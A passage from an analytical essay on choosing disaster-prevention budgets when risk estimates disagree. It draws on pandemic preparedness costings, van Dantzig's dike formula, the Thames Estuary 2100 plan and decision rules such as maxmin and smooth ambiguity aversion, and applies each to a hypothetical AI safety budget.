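Glennerster and colleagues evaluate a programme that would spend $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards on extra vaccine factories and supplies. It would let the world vaccinate 70% of its population within six months of a new pandemic, about seven months sooner than otherwise. They compare it with a fairly capable alternative, in which governments wait for the pandemic and then build factories as fast as they can. The programme costs $35 billion more in present value and prevents $539 billion more in losses, for a net gain of $504 billion.

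They also tried other sizes:

| Spending at the start | Net gain over waiting |
|---|---|
| $30 billion | $303 billion |
| $60 billion | $504 billion |
| $113 billion | $705 billion |

Returns fall as the programme grows, but the largest version is still the best of the three. Glennerster and colleagues chose the middle one partly because a larger programme might exceed what government budgets and international cooperation could support.

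The programme would be better than waiting unless pandemics were at least 20 times less likely than the baseline estimate. Suppose pandemic experts' estimates differed by a factor of 100, as the camps' estimates do in the worked case. If the baseline were the middle estimate, the experts with the lowest estimate would still support the programme, because theirs would be only ten times lower. If the baseline were the highest estimate, they would reject the programme, because theirs would be a hundred times lower.

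### Costing a list of capacities

In 2021 a panel of economic and financial experts used the other method to advise the G20 group of large economies. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021) has an annex that shows how they built the sum:

1. List the functions that preparedness requires, such as laboratories that can identify a new virus, and set a standard for each.
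2. Estimate what it would cost to close the gap between present capacity and the standard.
3. Subtract what private companies would pay, which the panel put at 15% of research and 30% of vaccine manufacturing capacity.
4. Divide the rest between national budgets and international aid. The panel assumed that aid would cover 88% of the cost in low-income countries and 24% in middle-income ones.

The panel worked from two earlier costings, one by the World Health Organization (WHO) and one by the consultancy McKinsey, and adjusted both. Public spending over the first five years, in billions of dollars, would be:

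| Capacity | Based on WHO | Based on McKinsey | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | 53 | 94 | 74 |
| Health systems | 60 | 66 | 63 |
| Vaccines, drugs and tests | 19 | 34 | 34 |
| Total | 131 | 194 | 171 |

The panel's total is $34 billion a year. It asked for at least $15 billion of this to come from international sources.

People who disagree about the chance of a pandemic can agree on these sums but may still dispute which measures to include. The panel left out measures against drug-resistant infections, which would add $9 billion a year. It also left out general health care in poorer countries, although weak health systems let outbreaks spread. Including that care would more than double the international share.

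The cost of a list also depends on the standard set for each item. The panel allowed $34 billion over five years for all vaccines, drugs and tests, while economists advising it recommended spending $60 billion at the start on vaccine capacity alone. The panel called its own figure very conservative and accepted that a larger investment would bring far greater benefits. Costing a list shows how much money is needed to meet a standard, but governments still need an estimate of pandemic losses to judge whether that standard is too low.

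The WHO and World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs, gaps* (2022) estimated a similar total of $31.1 billion a year, with a shortfall of $10.5 billion that international funding would have to cover. This only weakly supports the panel's figure, because the two institutions reused cost estimates from the panel and McKinsey. They also cite a review of ten studies in which the yearly cost per person ranged from under $1 for a short list of measures to $3–$5 for a full list.

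Deciding whether the list is worth buying requires an estimate of the probability of a pandemic. Suppose spending $34 billion a year on it would prevent a fifth of pandemics as bad as Covid-19. If one such pandemic occurs every 105 years, the spending lowers the yearly chance by about 0.19 percentage points and breaks even if a pandemic costs about $18 trillion. Covid-19 cost roughly $24 trillion in lost output and schooling, before counting any deaths. The list is worth buying on these assumptions, but it would not be if it prevented only a tenth of such pandemics and deaths were still left out.

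In September 2021, the White House published *American Pandemic Preparedness*, a plan with targets such as having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a threat. It put the cost at $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, including $24.2 billion for vaccines.

### What governments paid

Congress never funded the American plan as a whole, and the international requests did little better. The G20 panel had wanted a new fund with $10 billion a year. Governments launched the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, in September 2022, but Devpolicy's *Coughing up the funds for pandemic preparedness* (2022) put public pledges at $1.3 billion that month, and WHO (2023) reported $1.7 billion the next year. A later drive had raised $982 million by the end of its pledging event, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*.

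The Pandemic Fund had awarded $1.4 billion over three rounds by early 2026, according to its *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary* (2026). The $10 billion a year that the panel wanted would have come to about $34 billion by then, so the fund awarded roughly 4% of that. Countries applied for more than six times the money available. The fund says its grants "unlocked" over $10 billion from governments and other donors, but some of them might have spent that money anyway.

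Even the full requests were small next to the cost of responding to a pandemic. The panel's $34 billion a year is less than 0.04% of world GDP, about a hundredth of the share of GDP that the United States gave up during Covid-19 in Jones's comparison. The benefits exceeded the costs under almost any plausible estimate of the risk, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain the shortfall either.

Public health officials often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which funding rises after an outbreak and falls as people forget it. The main American programme for preparing hospitals had about $515 million in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001, and about $275 million in 2020. Glennerster and colleagues note that after Covid-19, manufacturers began closing vaccine production lines as demand fell. Electoral incentives may contribute to the cycle. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew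 Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, though a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

American policy since 2025 shows how quickly support for pandemic preparedness can fall. The government began withdrawing from the WHO that January, and in August the health department cancelled 22 vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, all using the mRNA technology behind the fastest Covid-19 vaccines. Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge* describes the wider dismantling of American foreign aid. The government still pledged $4.6 billion to the Global Fund in November 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States* (2025). That was down from $6 billion, and the money is for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.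 Congress must also approve American pledges, according to KFF's *U.S. Pledges to Upcoming Multilateral Health Replenishments*.

### Paying before the outbreak

The G20 panel proposed a fund with each country's contribution fixed in advance, so that it would not have to appeal for money every few years. Governments created the fund but kept contributions voluntary.

In 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological attacks and similar threats. These products have almost no other buyers, so companies needed to know the government would still have money when they finished developing them. After the ten years, Congress returned to yearly funding.

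An advance purchase agreement is a promise to buy a product before it exists. It gives a manufacturer a reason to invest, but not necessarily to hurry. Glennerster and colleagues report that Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while the capacity to make one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021. A company that receives the same price in March or September has little reason to pay for a faster factory. Glennerster and colleagues therefore prefer contracts for capacity, in which a government pays a yearly fee for the right to claim the factory in an emergency. The European Commission signed such contracts in 2023, reserving capacity for 325 million doses a year for up to €160 million a year.

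Factory capacity reserved for a pandemic can fail when the pandemic comes. The American company Emergent BioSolutions had a contract to keep factory space ready, but in 2021 it contaminated Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Glennerster and colleagues suggest letting manufacturers use reserved factories for ordinary vaccines between pandemics. This keeps the staff in practice and, in their model, recovers 70% of the cost.

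### Engineered pathogens

Past epidemics are a poor guide to the risk from a pathogen that someone designs to kill as many people as possible. Natural diseases rarely combine high lethality with easy spread and resistance to treatment, but someone might combine these traits in a laboratory. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the chance of human extinction from such threats in three ways.

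The first estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one.

Their second estimate began with a study of accidents in American laboratories that work with dangerous flu viruses. They doubled its figures to include deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to cover other countries, which gave a yearly chance of a pandemic between 0.016% and 0.8%. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would end in extinction, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary".

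For the third estimate, they extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks. In the terrorism data, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If this pattern holds for much larger attacks, about 1 in 70,000 attacks would kill over 5 billion people. They assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of the attacks that large would lead to extinction.

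The cost of saving a year of life is

*C*/(*N* × *L* × *R*),

where *C* is the cost of the programme, *N* the expected number of catastrophes in a century, *L* the life-years lost in each, and *R* the part of the risk that the programme removes. They set *C* at $250 billion for a century of better health systems worldwide and assumed that this would remove 1% of the extinction risk. If humanity would otherwise survive as long as a typical mammal species, extinction would cost about 10¹⁶ life-years. The 2% estimate then gives $250 billion/(0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or 12.5 cents per life-year.

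| Basis of the estimate | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, counting all future people | Cost per life-year, discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05 to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 0.00016 to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past wars and terrorism | 0.005 to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

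The highest estimate of the risk is over 10,000 times the lowest. But if all future people count, the programme is cheap under every estimate by the standards of rich countries, which often pay up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life. Someone who accepts the figure of 10¹⁶ life-years therefore doesn't need to settle the probability to judge the programme good value.

If discounting is applied, so that the calculation counts mainly people alive now and in the near future, the programme's cost-effectiveness depends on the risk model. The programme costs less than $100,000 per life-year only if the extinction risk is above about 1 in 4,000 per century. The survey figures are above that threshold, but the estimates from the other two models are below it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that, on those two models, basic health care would be a better purchase.

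All three rows also use a guess that the programme removes 1% of the risk. If it removes only 0.1%, every cost in the table is ten times higher. Because the estimates are so uncertain, Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend paying for further study of the risk before committing large sums.

### Applying the methods to AI

The risk of an AI catastrophe is more like that of an engineered pathogen than that of a natural pandemic, because there is no long record of past events like the one Marani and colleagues used. The effect of spending is also easier to estimate for vaccines than for AI safety, since trials measure how well a vaccine works and manufacturers know what a production line costs.

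A government or an industry could still cost a list. An invented one for the worked case might look like this:

| Capacity | Quantity and unit cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of new models before release | 20 models at $50 million | $1 billion |
| Monitoring of AI systems inside laboratories | 10 laboratories at $200 million | $2 billion |
| Safety research | 3,000 researchers at $1 million | $3 billion |
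| Staff and compute for emergencies | | $1 billion |
| Total | | $7 billion |

The three camps could agree on this total, a 7% safety share, without discussing the probability of catastrophe, but they would still disagree about whether to pay it. The list costs $70 billion over ten years. To break even, it must remove 0.7% of the risk by the highest camp's estimate, 7% by the middle camp's and 70% by the lowest camp's. With a list, however, they can argue over each item separately. The lowest camp might fund outside testing because it also catches ordinary faults, and reject the rest. A government can also use a list to see what its present budget leaves out, which it can't do with a safety share alone.

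A developer could reserve compute in much the same way, by selling some of it to customers on terms that let the developer take the chips back for safety work in an emergency. If sales recovered 70% of the cost, as in the vaccine model, reserving $5 billion of compute a year would cost the developer $1.5 billion a year. Researchers are harder to hold in reserve because they take years to train. Emergent's failure also suggests that the developer should rehearse the switch to safety work.

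Such a reserve is useful only if there is some warning. A new virus takes months to spread around the world, so extra vaccine factories can still save many lives after the first cases. An AI developer might get similar warning from a model that misbehaves in testing or causes a small accident, but the reserve doesn't reduce the risk if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself.

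## How flood defence and climate adaptation budgets are set

Flood engineers also spend money to protect against disasters that may not come for centuries, but they can regularly measure the hazard with tide gauges. In the 1950s a Dutch mathematician used such measurements to work out how much to spend on dikes. Under his rule, a tenfold error in the estimated chance of a flood changes the best budget by much less than a factor of ten. Dutch governments later wrote flood standards into law, and planners in London chose to build in stages and watch how fast the sea rises.

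### Van Dantzig's rule for the height of a dike

On 1 February 1953 a storm broke Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Engineers had once built dikes to withstand the highest flood seen at each place. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) looked instead for the dike height that minimises the total of building costs and expected flood damage.

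Tide records at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 followed a simple pattern, in which each extra metre of sea level was rarer than the last by about the same factor. If the present dike has a yearly flood probability of *p*₀, raising it by *X* metres therefore lowers the probability to

*p*₀*e*^(−*αX*).

Van Dantzig's cautious value for *α* was 2.6, which means that each added metre divides the probability by about 13.

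Raising the dike costs a fixed sum *I*₀ plus *k* for every metre. A flood destroys everything behind it, worth *V*. If *r* is the yearly interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth, the total cost in present value is

*I*₀ + *kX* + *p*₀*Ve*^(−*αX*)/*r*.

At the best height, a little more dike costs exactly as much as the expected damage it prevents, so *k* = *αp*₀*Ve*^(−*αX*)/*r*. Solving for *X* gives

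*X* = (1/*α*) ln(*αp*₀*V*/(*rk*)).

Van Dantzig put *p*₀ at 0.0038, or about 1 in 260 a year, *r* at 2% and *k* at 42 million guilders. He valued the goods behind the dike at 10 billion guilders and doubled this to allow for human lives and social disruption. The formula then gives raising the dike by 2.1 metres as the best choice. Dikes sink relative to the sea, and allowing for a metre a century increases this to about 2.5 metres. That would take the dike from 4.25 to 6.73 metres. Van Dantzig thought this combination of cautious values too pessimistic and judged about 6 metres safe enough.

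The doubling to account for lives and disruption adds only 27 centimetres. Van Dantzig wrote that the responsible authorities should choose the factor, because no scientific method could determine it.

### What a tenfold error costs

The starting probability *p*₀ appears only inside the logarithm. A value ten times higher adds ln 10/2.6, or 0.89 metres, however high or low the first estimate was. Leaving out sinking and the fixed cost, van Dantzig's figures give:

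| Estimated yearly flood probability | Best increase in height | Cost in guilders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0038% | 0.3 metres | 14 million |
| 0.038% | 1.2 metres | 51 million |
| 0.38% | 2.1 metres | 88 million |
| 3.8% | 3.0 metres | 125 million |

The highest probability is a thousand times the lowest, but the highest cost is only nine times the lowest. The new dike has the same flood probability in every row, about 1 in 62,000 a year, so people who disagree about the present danger can agree on how safe the new dike should be.

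Building a dike too low is a more expensive mistake than building it too high. If the true probability is ten times the estimate, the dike is 0.89 metres too low and costs society 108 million guilders more than the right height would. If the true probability is a tenth of the estimate, the extra height wastes only 23 million. This supports van Dantzig's choice of cautious values for the constants he was unsure about.

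Errors in *α* matter more, because it also appears outside the logarithm. If *α* were half as large, the best increase would be 3.7 metres instead of 2.1. Fifty years of tides provide little data for estimating it, since the rule concerns floods that might come once in thousands of years. The highest recorded floods tended to be higher than the pattern predicted, perhaps because a different type of storm caused them. Extrapolating from today's AI accidents to rarer, more severe ones has the same weakness.

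TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a textbook chapter, points out that the rule covers only water flowing over the top. A dike can also fail when water seeps underneath, and extra height does little to prevent that.

### When AI safety spending would work like a dike

An AI safety budget would share the logarithmic property if each equal increase in spending removed the same fraction of the remaining risk. Suppose that in the worked case every $50 billion divided the risk by ten. The lowest camp would then spend $33 billion over the decade, the middle camp $83 billion and the highest camp $133 billion. Their budgets would differ fourfold even though their estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold, and they could settle on a safety share between 3 and 13%.

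The property is much less useful if safety spending reduces risk slowly. If every $50 billion removed only a tenth of the remaining risk, a tenfold higher probability would add $1.1 trillion to the best budget, which is more than developers spend on all their research in the decade. The camp with the lowest risk estimate would spend nothing, the middle camp $354 billion and the camp with the highest estimate $1.4 trillion.

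The property also fails for some patterns of returns. If each doubling of spending removes another 10% of the original risk, the best budget is proportional to the probability, so it is $144 billion at 1% and $1.44 trillion at 10%. Data could hardly distinguish this curve from exponential decay, so a developer would not know whether a tenfold error in the probability adds a fixed sum to the budget or multiplies it by ten.

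In van Dantzig's model, a government can make the probability of a flood as low as it likes by paying for higher dikes. But on the exponential curve fitted to the worked case, the camp with the highest risk estimate would still expect a 4.7% chance of catastrophe after unlimited spending on AI safety.

### From a formula to Dutch law

The Dutch standards that grew out of this work set a flood probability for each region. The strictest, for the densely populated west, was 1 in 10,000 a year. The standard along the upper Rhine and Meuse was 1 in 1,250 a year.

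A fixed limit on flood probability becomes too lax as a country grows richer. Eijgenraam showed in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* that with economic growth the expected yearly loss matters more than the probability, and that under some conditions the best policy keeps this loss within a constant range. If the property behind a dike doubles in value, the flood probability has to halve, which takes another 27 centimetres of dike height at van Dantzig's *α*. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* proves that the best policy is periodic, with a large increase followed by a long wait. Each project has fixed costs, which makes this better than adding a few millimetres every year.

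In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making the standards at least ten times stricter, at an estimated cost of €11.5 billion. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* compared costs and benefits region by region and found that stricter standards were efficient in only three critical regions. Reducing the probability of flooding tenfold requires raising dikes by a similar amount wherever *α* is similar, but the damage prevented depends on what lies behind the dike.

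Cost-benefit analysis alone would leave people in poor or thinly populated areas with weak protection. Since 2017 Dutch law has therefore also aimed to limit each resident's yearly chance of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 by 2050. If a flood would kill 1% of the people in a neighbourhood, the dike there may fail at most once in 1,000 years on average. A stricter standard applies where cost-benefit analysis or the danger of many deaths at once calls for it.

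This limit can be applied to the worked case without putting a price on a life. The catastrophe would kill 1 in 800 of the world's people. The lowest and middle camps put a person's yearly risk well below the limit even with no safety spending. The highest camp puts it at about 1 in 80,000. A 20% safety share would lower that to 1 in 114,000, which meets the limit, but a 5% share would not lower it enough.

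If the catastrophe killed everyone, all three camps' risk estimates would exceed the limit. Even the lowest estimate would put each person's risk at 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the Dutch legal target. None of the four budgets removes more than 40% of that risk, so a government that applied the limit would have to restrict the AI systems themselves or find much more effective safeguards. The camps could agree that the budget is too small while still disagreeing about the danger.

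The Netherlands also protects the money by keeping it in a separate Delta Fund, which has paid for flood defence and fresh water supplies since 2013. The government plans contributions more than a decade ahead, and money left over at the end of a year stays in the fund. Parliament can still cut the fund, but only by openly changing a published plan, which makes flood spending less likely to shrink as memories of the last disaster fade.

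### The Thames plan and its triggers

London's planners had to decide how to protect the city until 2100 without knowing how far the sea would rise. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. The plan uses adaptive pathways, a method in which planners lay out several sequences of steps and decide later which to follow and when. The method is related to robust decision making, a way of testing plans against many possible futures.

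According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the work until 2035 consists mostly of maintaining existing defences and planning their upgrades. These low-regret steps are worth taking however fast the sea rises. The expensive decision concerns the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that closes against very high tides. The agency could upgrade it, build a new one further downstream or create areas to store floodwater. Postponing a £20 billion barrier by 15 years saves about £7 billion in present value at a discount rate of 3%.

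The agency watches ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of times the barrier closes. It reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten. The updates change only the dates, not the planned heights of the walls.

One threshold is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. Beyond that, engineers would have too little time for maintenance, and the barrier might fail when London needed it. The barrier closes when a tide would otherwise overtop the walls upstream, so higher walls mean fewer closures. The original plan set 2065 as the deadline for raising the walls.

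The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reviewed the agency's first ten years of monitoring. The sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911. But closures of the Thames Barrier showed no statistically significant increase. The number of closures varies widely with the weather, and there were 50 in 2013–14 but five or fewer in most years.

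According to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050 and the decision about the barrier from 2050 to 2040. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* attributes the change for the walls to a new simulation of future closures, which included updated climate data and natural tidal cycles. Planners therefore acted on a forecast, years before the number of closures itself had changed. If they had waited for 50 closures a year to become normal, they would have had no time to raise the walls.

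Even the earlier dates may be too late. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, instead of 2070. A replacement could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. Work might have to start in 2030 for it to be ready by 2060, ten years before the plan's deadline for choosing what to build. According to the report, closures were also expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the walls. Publicly, the agency said only that it was assessing its options.

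On this evidence, the monitoring worked better than the timetable. The agency noticed that conditions were changing and revised its plan, but a trigger for the next step is useful only if it leaves enough time to finish that step.

That step also needs funding. The IET, a British engineering institution, reported a funding gap in the plan, which was estimated to cost £16 billion. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* describes a letter in which the plan's advisers told the environment secretary that long-term funding was essential. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, which examines the Dutch flood programme, distinguishes technical signposts from political ones. A tide gauge can measure sea level, which is a technical signpost, but no instrument can show whether ministers will still be willing to pay in 2040.

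### The gap in adaptation finance

Poorer countries also face rising seas, droughts and storms, but they depend partly on money from abroad to adapt to climate change. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates each year how much they need. Its November 2026 report puts the need at roughly $305 billion a year by 2035, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026).

Developed countries provided between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in adaptation finance in 2024, about a tenth of the need. International public finance had grown by only $1 billion in a year, according to allAfrica (2026). Countries at the 2025 climate summit called for tripling adaptation finance by 2035, which would still cover at most 29% of the need. Xinhua's *UNEP urges increase in adaptation financing as climate risks intensify* (2026) reports that finance between developing countries rose from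 $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024.

Analysts estimate how much adaptation funding is needed either by modelling what protection would cost or by taking the costs that governments state in their climate plans and extrapolating to other countries. *Adaptation finance gap* (Watkiss, Butera and colleagues, 2025) gives $310 billion a year from models and $365 billion from national plans. Like the pandemic costings, both figures depend on how much protection people consider enough. Governments hoping for aid have a reason to list generous plans, though some may leave out costs they have not yet studied.

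The comparison overstates the shortfall in donor funding, because countries also spend their own money and private investors can finance some projects. It also sets finance in 2024 against needs in 2035. But better estimates would not close the gap, because present finance would cover only a fifth of the need even if the true figure were half the estimate.

Dutch law assigns responsibility for meeting flood standards, and a fund helps to pay for them. The United Nations figure, by contrast, does not require any particular country to pay. An international estimate of the "AI safety gap" would probably have as little effect as that figure unless governments also agreed on how much each should pay.

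### What carries over to AI

A government could plan AI safety in steps, as London does for flood defence. It could begin with outside testing and the training of senior researchers, which would be useful under a wide range of risk estimates, and prepare costlier measures without committing to them. Emergency powers to limit a model's use, for example, cost little to draft. However, London can postpone its largest expense because the present barrier already protects the centre against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year. Nobody can show that existing AI safeguards give comparable protection, so postponing the main spending on AI safety is riskier.

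The hazard from AI also changes much faster than the hazard from rising seas. At the recent rate, the sea would rise about 11 centimetres in the 30 years it might take to build a new barrier. Suppose that some measure of a model's dangerous abilities doubled every six months, as Anthropic's compute spending recently did. Between reviews held every five years, the measure would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold. If a safeguard took two years to develop, work would have to start when the measure was at a sixteenth of the dangerous level. A safety share that rises with capability could include triggers for starting this early, but only if the measure gave reliable warning.

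London's planners could act on a forecast of barrier closures because they broadly accepted the model behind it, but AI forecasts are disputed. If a developer agreed to spend more on safety once a catastrophe became likely enough, the camp with the highest risk estimate would think that condition had already been met, while the camp with the lowest might never agree. The developer could avoid this argument by tying the increase to something observable, such as a model completing a specified dangerous task in a test, though the camps would have to choose the task beforehand.

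Flood engineers can also measure much of what they buy. A surveyor can check the height of a wall, and the Environment Agency's inspectors grade more than 3,000 defences along the Thames. In 2021, 97.5% met their target condition, just below the agency's goal of 98%, and the agency knew which ones to repair. AI developers can measure protection against jailbreaks in a similar way, but they have no equivalent of the surveyor's measurement or van Dantzig's *α* for a model's behaviour in untested situations.

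The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences along the Thames, and one low stretch of wall can let the water in, however high the rest is. Under an 1879 law, the agency can repair a neglected wall in London and charge the owner. A government that relied on AI developers' own safety budgets would need a similar power over the least careful developer, because extra spending by the others would not make up for its failures.

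## Choosing a budget when no probability is agreed

A laboratory or a government may have to set its safety budget before research has settled how large the risk is. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. Some require weights on the competing estimates, while others use only the range of those estimates. The rules also differ in how much the worst possibility affects the choice. In the worked case, people who accept the same net-benefit table but use different rules can arrive at safety budgets anywhere from 0% to 33%.

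### Ellsberg's urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, some red and some black. The known urn has 50 of each colour, and nobody has any information about the mix in the unknown urn. A player chooses an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the known urn. No probabilities fit this pattern, because preferring the known urn for both colours implies that red and black each have a less than even chance in the unknown urn, and the two chances must add up to one.

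Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that choices favoring known odds over unknown ones are deliberate and orderly. Economists now call this preference ambiguity aversion. It violates the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a rational person acts as if every event had a probability. Savage himself showed the same preference when Ellsberg tested him.

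Ellsberg observed that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. His rule scores an option by a weighted average of its value under the person's best estimate and its value under the worst estimate they consider possible. The first value has weight *ρ*, the person's confidence in their best estimate, and the second has weight 1 − *ρ*.

A little doubt about one's own estimate can affect the best safety budget more than the estimate itself. The sceptic described earlier gives the lowest, middle and highest camps weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and so would spend nothing on safety. If the sceptic is only 95% confident in these weights and gives the other 5% to the highest camp's estimate, the effective probability rises from 0.28% to 0.77% and the best share to 20%. At 89% confidence, the best share is 33%.

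### Averaging the camps

The simplest rule ignores ambiguity. Each camp gets a weight *w*, the weights add up to one, and the decision-maker picks the share *a* with the highest average net benefit:

*w*₁*B*(*a*, *p*₁) + *w*₂*B*(*a*, *p*₂) + *w*₃*B*(*a*, *p*₃).

Weighting the three estimates equally gives an average probability of 3.7% and a safety share of 33%, while the sceptic's weights give a share of zero. The share also depends on the type of average. Some forecasters prefer to combine opinions using the geometric mean, which here gives a probability of 1% and a safety share of 20%.

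Climate scientists often average the forecasts of competing models. In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2026) objects that there is no compelling reason to give every model equal weight, and that climate scientists have found no generally reliable way to set unequal weights. The objection applies more strongly to AI, since scientists can at least check climate models against past temperatures.

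Defenders of averaging can reply that any budget implies a judgement about the risk. This reply works for one person with one set of beliefs, but a committee still has to agree on the weights to use in the average.

### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the urn choices differently. A player with too little information to settle on one probability for the unknown urn considers a whole set of them, *C*, and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility:

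value of *a* = the minimum, over all *p* in *C*, of E*ₚ*[*u*(*a*)].

The player then picks the option with the highest value. A bet on red from the unknown urn might have no chance of winning, so it is valued the same as $0. The same bet on the known urn has an even chance of winning.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a set of axioms acts as if following this rule. One axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever the proportion of colours in it. Another axiom, certainty-independence, requires that mixing each of two options with the same certain outcome never changes which is better. Savage's theory requires this for uncertain outcomes as well.

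To apply the rule to the worked case, add the cost of safety spending to the expected loss that remains. In billions of dollars:

| Safety share | Total expected cost at 0.1% | Total expected cost at 1% | Total expected cost at 10% | Worst net gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 140 | 950 | 9,050 | −40 |
| 20% | 270 | 900 | 7,200 | −170 |
| 33% | 390 | 930 | 6,330 | −290 |

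The highest of the three camps' estimates gives the worst total for every share. The smallest of these worst totals is $6,330 billion, so maxmin picks 33%. The main objection to the rule is that the other two camps' estimates don't affect the answer. Manski calls the rule extremely conservative. Its defenders can reply that *C* should include only probabilities that someone has good reasons to hold, and that maxmin still counts the cost of protection. If the highest credible estimate were 1%, the rule would pick 20%.

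### Total cost or net gain

The last column of the table shows a common error, which is to apply maxmin to the net gain over doing nothing. Every positive budget might lose money, while the net gain from a budget of zero is always zero, so the same rule and figures now give 0% instead of 33%.

It is a mistake to treat doing nothing as a safe baseline, because its expected cost is $100 billion, $1 trillion or $10 trillion, depending on which camp is right. Subtracting that cost removes the catastrophe from the comparison. Certainty-independence allows an analyst to subtract a sum from every outcome only if the sum is the same whichever camp is right.

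The error also favours whatever people are already doing. Maxmin on net gains picks a 5% share if the baseline is 5%, and a 20% share if the baseline is 20%. It can pick another option only if every camp thinks that option would do at least as well as the baseline. *Better difference-making views* raises the related objection that judging actions this way favours a default option and can lead to general inaction.

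Donors who want to be sure that their own gift does good are especially likely to make this mistake. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas et al., 2022) shows that combining this wish with risk aversion can be collectively self-defeating. Suppose a thousand funders can each back a separate project that is equally likely to save three lives or cause one death. A funder who fears doing harm may refuse. If all of them accept, they will almost certainly save lives overall, about a thousand on average.

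### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, allow degrees of caution between averaging and maxmin. Let *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃ be an option's expected utility according to each camp, and let the weights *μ* measure how credible each camp is. The value of the option is

*μ*₁*φ*(*U*₁) + *μ*₂*φ*(*U*₂) + *μ*₃*φ*(*U*₃).

If *φ* is a straight line, the rule is ordinary averaging. If *φ* bends downwards, a camp that expects a very bad result counts for more than its weight. A convenient choice is *φ*(*x*) = −*e*^(−*αx*)/*α*, where a larger *α* means more aversion to ambiguity. As *α* grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin.

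To get a feel for *α*, imagine being told that the true expected cost is equally likely to be zero or $10 trillion. A person who is neutral towards ambiguity would find this as bad as a certain cost of $5 trillion, and a more averse person would find it worse. For the sceptic with weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, measuring utility as minus the total expected cost in trillions of dollars gives:

| *α* | Equally bad certain cost | Best safety share |
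|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.0 trillion | 0% |
| 0.1 | $6.2 trillion | 0% |
| 0.2 | $7.2 trillion | 5% |
| 0.3 | $7.9 trillion | 20% |
| 0.5 | $8.6 trillion | 33% |

With equal weights on the camps, the best share is 33% at every level of aversion.

The smooth model's main attraction is that it separates beliefs from caution. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that maxmin mixes the two, because a wide set of probabilities can reflect either poor information or a cautious temperament. With the smooth model, committee members who disagree about a budget can find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about how cautious to be.

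However, the camps are unlikely to agree on the weights the model needs. The model also treats uncertainty about which camp is right as an ordinary gamble, with those weights as the odds. In 2010, the economist Larry Epstein used thought experiments like Ellsberg's to argue that someone who distrusts unknown odds may distrust the weights too. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to Epstein, argues that the model handles these experiments without difficulty.

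### Minimax regret

Savage proposed a rule that needs no weights. The regret of an option is how far it falls short of the best choice in hindsight, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, write it as

min over *c* of max over *s* of [max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)],

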